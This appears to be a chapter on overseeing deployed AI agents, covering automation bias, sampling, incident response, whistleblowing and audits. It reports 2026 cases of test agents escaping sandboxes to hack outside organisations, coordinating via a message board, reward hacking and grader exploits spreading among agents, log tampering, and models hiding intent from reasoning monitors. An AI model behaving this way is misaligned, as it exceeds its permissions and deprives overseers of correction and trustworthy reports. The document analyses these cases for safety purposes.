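Requiring a person to approve an AI system's decisions protects customers only if that person will reject them when they are wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 to about 20 per cent.

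The study compares good suggestions with bad ones, so it does not show how the same doctors would have done alone. Insurance adjusters may also behave differently from radiologists. Still, the doctors were trained specialists doing their own job, and their expertise only partly protected them from bad suggestions. The insurer can measure the same effect by adding known errors to the adjusters' queue, with a safeguard that keeps any planted refusal from reaching a customer. If adjusters catch six of twenty planted errors, the chief operating officer should stop treating an adjuster's signature as strong protection. The insurer could then ask adjusters to record their own view of a claim before they see the agent's recommendation.

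#### How large a sample has to be

The calculation behind the insurer's 300 test calls also works for an agent in use. If a share p of its actions is harmful and an analyst reads n actions chosen at random, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1 per cent), a sample of 1,000 actions has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. For other small values of p, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of roughly 3/p.

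The formula holds only if every action was equally likely to be selected. An analyst who reads only Tuesday's calls learns nothing about the calls made during Friday's hailstorm. She must also recognise every harmful action she reads. If she misses half of them, her chance of noticing at least one falls to about 39 per cent with 1,000 actions and 78 per cent with 3,000, and she needs to read about 6,000 to return to 95 per cent.

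Even under good conditions, reading 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, and on average three of them record harmful calls. The insurer would find more harmful calls by reading every complaint and the transcript of every call in which the customer asked for a human. It should still read a smaller random sample to find problems that nobody thought to look for.

Sampling often misses rare events, as Anthropic discovered in the summer of 2026. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over. When it searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, it found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about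 a 12 per cent chance of including any of the six. A 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000.

### From the first alert to the repair

Suppose a caller tells a claims supervisor that the AI agent has just read out another customer's address and medical details. A complaint like this is as good a way to detect an incident as an alarm, and the supervisor should respond to it in the same way.

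She pauses the agent at once and sends its calls to staff. This containment should not wait until somebody knows the cause. An engineer copies the logs before restarting or cleaning anything, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

The weekend rota names an incident lead, who makes the decisions until she closes the incident or hands it to another named person. She should not be the engineer doing the repair, because he will be busy, or the manager who approved the faulty version, because he has a reason to defend that decision. Without a lead, three managers might each assume another had called the vendor.

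The insurer should write down in advance what the lead has to escalate. For example, any disclosure of one customer's data to another might go to the chief risk officer within an hour. Otherwise the lead has to decide whether the matter is serious enough to disturb a senior colleague at the weekend, and she may get it wrong when the early signs are ambiguous.

The insurer then needs to notify the customer whose details the agent disclosed and say what the caller heard, even if it can't yet explain the disclosure. It should also tell the vendor, whose other clients may have the same fault. Regulators may have to be notified within a legal deadline, and the incident plan should list those deadlines so that nobody has to look them up during an incident.

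The investigators then look for the cause. They might find that the agent identifies callers by phone number and that two customers share a number. They should also ask why none of the test calls involved a shared number, and search the logs for earlier callers who heard the wrong details and did not complain.

To fix the problem, the vendor might make the agent ask for a claim number as well. The insurer adds calls from shared numbers to its standard tests. The chief operating officer allows a restart only after the head of motor claims shows that the corrected agent passes these tests.

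### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had run these tests without their usual safeguards because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

#### OpenAI missed several warnings

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. From May onwards, some of them found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages in an internal software service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while looking for solutions to their test. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July.

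The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe a series of earlier signals:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders who later handle the July outage are unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
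| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator access to the software service | Staff rebuild the service and restart cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity | Staff stop the test and, on 20 July, connect it to Hugging Face |

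Hugging Face had therefore detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was also notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. Executives received regular reports, and a board committee oversaw the review.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted the June decision, which is easy to criticise in hindsight. On-call staff may have seen little cause for alarm, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. But the activity had spread beyond the agents' own test environments, and a written rule could have made that a reason to pause even if staff were not alarmed. The July response is harder to excuse. The team closed the security hole and restored the service,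 as it might have after an ordinary fault. Tests resumed two days later, although the leaders in charge did not yet understand how the agents had been cooperating.

OpenAI has since decided that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building software that ends a test when nobody answers the page, and it is defining who may stop a run, who notifies outsiders and who approves a restart. The 30-minute rule will sometimes interrupt expensive work over a false alarm. That seems acceptable in a test of hacking ability, where a mistaken pause mostly causes delay.

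#### Anthropic revised its first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. It published an account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incident dated from April.

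According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The model Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

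Anthropic's first search had also been incomplete. In August, the company found transcripts it had missed, including from the January incident with the broken abort command. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Publishing early was still right, because the affected organisations needed to act and other developers could check their own tests. But a company should label a first diagnosis as provisional and set a date to revisit it. If Anthropic had stopped at "the connection was misconfigured", it would have fixed the connection and learned much less about its models. It has since signed an agreement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

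Anthropic now runs software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. The company has also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task is solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if someone has left the connection open, whereas the description "you do not have internet access" would then be false.

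#### Meta disclosed much less

On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). According to Shepparton News, Meta said it was investigating and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests. Sources told Mann (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Huo (2026), an NPR reporter, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague.

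Outsiders cannot judge from a short statement how quickly Meta noticed the incident or whether its supervision has improved, though that may be all a company can responsibly publish in the first days. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Three developers reported incidents within weeks, and two of them used the same tester, so a shared log would also help companies discover that they have the same problem.

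### Agents that pick up cheating from one another

The OpenAI agents influenced each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board, as if that were permission. Others read the same board and declined to take part. A supervisor who checked only one agent would have missed this influence.

Experiments suggest that the problem is general. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six models. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. In the first experiments, Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the test, which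 the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Only the teams had been told, in one sentence, that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44 per cent) cheated, so the sentence caused the early cheating, rather than being in a team. Anyone who writes instructions for agents should note that one sentence can have this much effect.

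The later spread of cheating did depend on other agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid set up these situations deliberately, so the percentages are not estimates of how often agents will cheat in ordinary work.

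Google DeepMind saw something similar when it set 100 agents to work together on 71 open mathematical problems. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the agents had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had supposedly solved the other 34. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14 per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, while about a quarter raised the alarm.

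These results undermine the common practice of using a clean sample of one day's work to predict the rate of harm on the next, because a single entry in a shared file can change the behaviour of a whole group of agents within half an hour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly argues that a group of agents is not necessarily safe because each member is.

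Companies that run several agents together should therefore test them together and monitor whatever they share. Suppose the insurer adds a payments agent that can read the claims agent's notes, and the claims agent writes that payments under $500 need no approval. The payments agent may treat the note as a rule. Pausing the claims agent would not help, because the note would still be there. The supervisor should be able to pause both agents and remove the note. The payments agent should accept rules only from a file that people control. If agents can report suspicious behaviour, as some did at DeepMind, a person should receive the reports.

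### Automated monitors and their limits

In August, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team observed that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. No team of people could have read 481 million transcripts, or watched 1,200 agents exchange messages through the night. An automated monitor can read everything as it happens and stop an action before it takes effect.

The developers' own tests support using monitors. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but they did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour from its own incidents. But both companies knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI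 had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for these behaviours. The results are therefore good evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of the same incidents, but weaker evidence that they would catch a different one.

Monitors also produce more alarms than people can review. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 per cent of the total. Reading them at one minute each would have taken people more than 150,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude do the second stage. People who face many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic admits that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

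The system under supervision can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran a different set of monitors on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, so it was doing no real harm, and the monitors accepted this. A monitor that judges actions mainly by the reasons given for them will be least reliable when those reasons are bad but plausible.

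Reading a model's written reasoning is still worthwhile. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide cheating, and that they wrote about these attempts quite openly. But training can remove this openness without stopping the cheating, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions from the monitor but still cheated often. A company that counted only the monitor's warnings could have mistaken this model for a safer one.

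Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic likewise modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Developers cannot ignore misbehaviour that a monitor finds, but they can fix the task that encouraged it.

Most companies do not train models, but they can still use more than one kind of monitor. The insurer could have an AI model from another developer review every call and flag doubtful answers for the supervisor. Ordinary software could also block any rejection letter that lacks an adjuster's signature. This software cannot assess hail damage, but the claims agent's explanations have no effect on whether it releases the letter.

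## Honest records and safe ways to raise concerns

The insurer's log may list every refusal the claims agent recommended as reviewed by an adjuster. But if she signed forty-one refusals in twenty minutes, she had less than half a minute for each, and most of those entries are probably false. Supervisors, auditors and directors rely on such entries because they did not see the work. They need people to write honest records when they do the work, and anyone who knows a record is wrong to tell them.

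### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

Suppose a regulator asks in November why the agent refused hail claims in May. Some of the people who approved the agent may have left, and hindsight will affect how the rest remember the decision. The regulator should still be able to tell from the file what the insurer knew and who decided what.

| Record | What it has to show | Who writes it | Who may add a correction |
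|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The tasks, customers and limits the insurer had in mind before testing | Head of motor claims | Head of motor claims |
| Test results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the transcripts | Staff who ran the tests | The same staff |
| Dissent | The objection and the reply to it | The objector, then the decision-maker | Each for their own words |
| Approval | The decision, reasons, conditions and expiry date | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer |
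| Later changes | Old and new versions, the reason, and who approved the change | Software, with a reason from the engineer | The engineer |
| Incidents | When staff first had a warning, paused the agent and told customers, and what they thought the cause was | Incident lead | Incident lead and later investigators |

A correction here means a dated note beside the original entry. Nobody should overwrite the original, even when it was wrong. Anthropic's July explanation of its testing incidents was mistaken, but anyone judging what the company did in July needs to know what it believed then.

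The rule about failed runs matters because teams can mislead a reader without writing anything false. Suppose a weak agent has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the team runs the test five times, the agent has about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of passing at least once. A file that contains only the passing run would make the agent look reliable.

People whose pay depends on a record should not be its only source. An insurance adjuster with a daily target has a reason to mark files "reviewed" without reading them, so the insurer's software should also log when she opened each file and when she signed it. She could still leave a file open without reading it, but the log would make the crudest falsehoods easy to find, such as signing a file she never opened.

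Once a year, the insurer could give an old file to an employee who had no part in the decision and ask her to explain who approved the agent, on what evidence and over whose objections. If she can't, an outsider couldn't either. This would take about a day and test the file more directly than checking that every form is present.

Keeping records also has drawbacks. Staff who expect to see their emails in court may move difficult conversations to the phone. A company can limit this by asking for a few short records of decisions instead of preserving every exchange. It should also delete recordings of customers' calls when it no longer needs them, because they contain medical and financial details that a decision record can usually leave out.

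### Checking public statements against practice

The insurer tells customers that a trained employee reviews every refusal. Someone outside the communications and claims departments should keep a list of such statements, with the exact wording, the evidence for each, any exceptions, the person who confirmed it and the date of the next check. Statements with words like "every" and "always" deserve the most attention, since one exception makes them false. When the claims team changes how it reviews refusals, the insurer has to update the statement or stop making it.

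Promises about a company's reasons are harder to check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's conduct since its restructuring, points to a requirement that the company consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. Test scores cannot show whether OpenAI has complied. An outsider would need a record, made at the time, of the reasons people gave for each decision, and even then the people who wrote it might have left out commercial reasons.

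Some statements are shared aims rather than promises. In a July 2025 paper, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere described the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The technology site The Next Web (TNW, 2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's later model Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI calls this an open research priority, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for the risk of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI did not break a contract, and it reported the decline in its own documentation. But a company that publicly supports an aim should state whether it is making progress towards it.

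#### OpenAI's assurances about its tests

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. But in the weeks leading up to the Hugging Face break-in, the state alleges, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies.

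These are one side's allegations, but OpenAI had already conceded that its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on these tests, so it was not overseeing the tests constantly. Whether OpenAI misled anyone may depend on exactly what it had promised, and whether a reasonable reader would have thought the promise covered research tests as well as products.

The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded that the company was slow to disclose incidents: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The quotation appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) and two co-authors who also help AI whistleblowers.

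Checking a list of public statements could have exposed the gap in monitoring before July, without anyone having to predict what the agents would do. To confirm a statement such as "we monitor our models during testing", someone would have had to ask which tests the monitors covered. They would have learned that the monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI could then have extended the monitors or narrowed the statement.

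### What happens to a concern

Checks of this kind miss things that only insiders know. Suppose an adjuster at the insurer realises that her whole team signs refusals without reading the files, and that her manager knows. He is responsible for the reviews, so she needs a way to raise the problem with someone else.

She should be able to report by phone, online or in person, to someone outside the claims department. The recipient should immediately give the report a case number and a date, so that nobody can later deny receiving it. The EU's whistleblowing directive gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report. The recipient should also ask whether customers are at risk now. In this case they are, so the insurer can have a second team reread recent refusals without revealing why.

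The details in her report can identify her even if her name is left off. Perhaps sixty people know how the reviews work, but only twelve work weekends and only three attended the meeting she describes. If the investigator repeats details of that meeting to the manager, the manager has a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported it. The investigator should remove such details or gather the same evidence from another source. Here the signing times would be enough, and any routine check might have found them. Anonymous reporting also makes it difficult to ask follow-up questions, so the system should let her exchange messages through the case number.

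The investigator must not report to anyone the concern might implicate. At the insurer, an internal auditor could take this case because internal auditors do not help run the reviews. For a concern about the chief executive, the chair of the board's audit committee should choose an outside investigator, and the chief executive should not see the file.

The investigation needs a deadline, or a difficult case can stay open until the reporter gives up. The EU directive generally allows three months for feedback. Customers shouldn't have to wait that long for their money, so the insurer should set a separate, much shorter deadline for deciding whether to pause or change anything during the investigation. After the investigation, the insurer should tell the adjuster what the investigator found and what will change, even if privacy rules prevent it from telling her how it disciplined the manager.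 An employee who hears nothing may reasonably assume that nobody acted, and the next employee with a concern may not bother to report it.

If the deadline passes, or if she thinks the answer is wrong, the case should go automatically to the board's risk committee, so that she doesn't have to persuade the people who disagreed with her to pass it on. The insurer should also tell her in plain language how to contact the state insurance regulator and that she doesn't need permission to do so.

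Retaliation can come months after a report, as a poor appraisal or a reorganisation. For a year after a report, someone outside the department should review any dismissal, demotion or pay cut that affects the employee who made it, and ask for supporting evidence that predates the report. This also protects the company, because employees who report concerns sometimes do bad work or break rules, and an employer with dated evidence can show that it would have acted anyway.

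#### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured how well internal reporting channels find dangerous AI systems, but research on other companies is somewhat encouraging. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at US public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. This does not prove that the channels prevented the fines and lawsuits, because good managers may attract more reports and also break fewer laws. It does suggest that a company should not treat a rise in reports as bad news.

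In its 2024 report on 1,921 cases of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43 per cent of them, about three times as many as internal audit. About half of the tips came from employees. The figures cover only discovered frauds, and fraud is easier to recognise than an AI risk. A clerk who sees a forged invoice knows something is wrong, but a researcher who thinks a test is too weak may be disagreeing with colleagues who know as much as she does.

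Reporting channels can also harm the people who use them. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and to the bank's ethics hotline. To check whether its own channel works, an insurer should count how many reports led to a change and how many of the people who reported still work there a year later.

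### What California's SB 53 protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks don't involve any. California tried to fill part of that gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

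A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee's report of such a risk must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and inform officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because the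 company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A data engineer who notices tampering, or a contractor who reads disturbing transcripts, may see a danger first and have no protection under this law. Other state employment law may still protect them if they report something illegal.

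SB 53's list of recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. If an employee gives the same document to the attorney general and to a nonprofit that tests AI models, SB 53 protects only the disclosure to the attorney general. An insurer that only deploys an AI agent is not a frontier developer, so its adjusters would have to rely on ordinary law and the company's own policy.

### How much the companies publish

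In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compared how much seven AI developers disclosed about their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had published its full policy.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy in July 2025 | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in full | The policy, a reporting line and answers to all 16 survey questions |
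| Anthropic | Fragments | A voluntary commitment in its safety framework and a comment on progress |
| Google DeepMind | Fragments | The code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Fragments | References in its code of conduct, a reporting line and a full harassment policy |
| xAI | Not published | Answers to all 16 survey questions |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zhipu AI | Nothing | Nothing |

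The comparison predates SB 53, the California law that now requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and tell covered employees about their rights. The law does not require them to publish the policy. Publication lets employees read the rules before they need them, and lets outsiders ask whether a company followed them in a particular case. But the institute's table measures disclosure, not how companies treat people who speak up. OpenAI ranked first in it, and about a year later became the subject of the industry's most prominent dispute over dismissed safety staff.

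### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

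A week later, the three published a four-page letter and separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
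| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni calls the reasons a pretext and believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the news site The Information. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify restricting METR's access.

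OpenAI rejects this account. It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

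Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three employees and gave the handling of information as its reason. Wang accepts that she accessed the email. The two sides disagree about whether the employees broke the rules and whether that was OpenAI's real motive. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have authorised Korbak to talk to METR, and he might still have sent something he had no authority to share. It is equally possible that he stayed within his role and that managers disliked what METR learned.

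Koch and the other two advocates argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. They note that the dismissals came two days after the company's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditors. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can welcome an evaluator and still limit what employees may send it. The lack of detail is more telling. OpenAI might withhold specifics from the public to protect the employees' privacy or its own legal position, but that would not explain withholding them from the employees. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

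An independent reviewer could largely settle the matter without publishing secrets. The reviewer would need the messages, the rules in force when the employees sent them, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things. Dated notes from before the employees became inconvenient would support the company. The employees' account would be more credible if the rules for talking to METR were vague or if managers had tolerated the same conduct in others.

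Other disputes follow the same pattern. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported on a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue for stronger protection in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and write of the January case that almost nobody can prove retaliation. They are probably right, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard for an honest employer to clear itself. It would help whichever side is telling the truth if the employer put its reasons in writing and someone outside the reporting line reviewed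 them before the dismissal took effect.

### What a company may fairly keep secret

OpenAI's general point that it cannot work without trusting people with secrets deserves weight. An employee who publishes a working method for getting past a model's bioweapon filters could cause the harm she fears. Stolen weights, unpatched security holes and customers' medical records are also dangerous in the wrong hands.

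These reasons justify limits on who receives the information, but they rarely justify withholding it from everyone outside the company. An outside evaluator can read transcripts under an agreement that delays publication until a fix is ready. OpenAI has described some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. Such terms should state in writing which employees may share what, and who decides doubtful cases. Otherwise, someone like Korbak has to guess what he may share and risks losing his job if he guesses wrong.

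Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, have a much weaker justification. A former employee can breach one by saying "I think this company is careless", which reveals no secret. In 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong one. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Decoder reported that the company did not dispute that such clauses existed, but said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign. Even if so, much of the harm remains, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out.

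The insurer can apply the same distinction in its employment contracts. It may bar staff from disclosing customers' files, security details and the vendor's code, with an explicit exception for reports to regulators and to the company's own channel. It should not stop a departing adjuster from saying that nobody reads the refusals.

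## Internal audit and outside assessors

An adjuster who knows that nobody reads the claims agent's refusals may never report it, so the insurer also needs auditors to check for themselves. An auditor takes something the company claims or relies on, such as "a trained employee reviews every refusal", compares it with a written standard, and gathers enough evidence to judge whether it is true. The agent could pass all its tests even if nobody reviewed its refusals, because the tests measure how often it answers correctly.

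Auditors can apply this method to a single sentence. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Testing a model would not have revealed this gap between the public wording and the private evidence.

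Tests can still supply evidence for an audit if the testers explain what they were trying to show. OpenAI wants reports on outside evaluations to state which claim the test setup was meant to support. A reader would then see that 300 calls about car damage handled without a problem are no evidence that a supervisor can stop the agent.

### The case for internal auditors

Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that leading AI developers need internal auditors, partly because many directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. For example, a head of research whose career would benefit from a release might play down its dangers. The chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of the risks.

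Schuett cites a survey of 51 experts in which 86 per cent agreed that frontier AI developers should have an internal audit team. In 2023 he found no public evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had one.

He admits that the evidence is limited. Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, but none measured its effect on dangerous AI. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault. An internal audit team costs money, annoys busy people and may delay a release by weeks or months if it finds a serious flaw in the risk assessment.

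Schuett also considers whether an audit team might create a false sense of security, but he doubts that people at AI companies would rely on it too much. He may be right about researchers, who see the problems every day. Directors are easier to reassure, because the audit report may be the only independent account they get.

### From choosing a subject to checking the repair

Before the first audit, the board approves a charter that lets auditors read documents, attend meetings and interview staff. If a manager refuses them access, they can report it to the board. Once the charter is approved, the chief audit executive proposes subjects for the coming year, starting with the areas where the most risk remains after existing controls.

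*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample plan for a developer, with 100 days for checking the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, 100 for its safety filters and 80 for incident response. The paper sorts audit subjects into three levels. Audits of a model examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. Audits of governance are the cheapest and stay current longest.

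Governance audits can also miss what a company does in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and incident policies that might have impressed an auditor who read nothing else, but it had failed to fix known security holes.

How much auditors can conclude depends on what they can see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who has the authority to decide, and written procedures show how a control should work, but auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out whether it works. If the company withholds these, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance, a recognised lower grade of audit opinion. Developers have good reason to guard model weights and security details, but they can let auditors examine such material for a fixed period in a room with no outside connection,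 and record what the auditors do.

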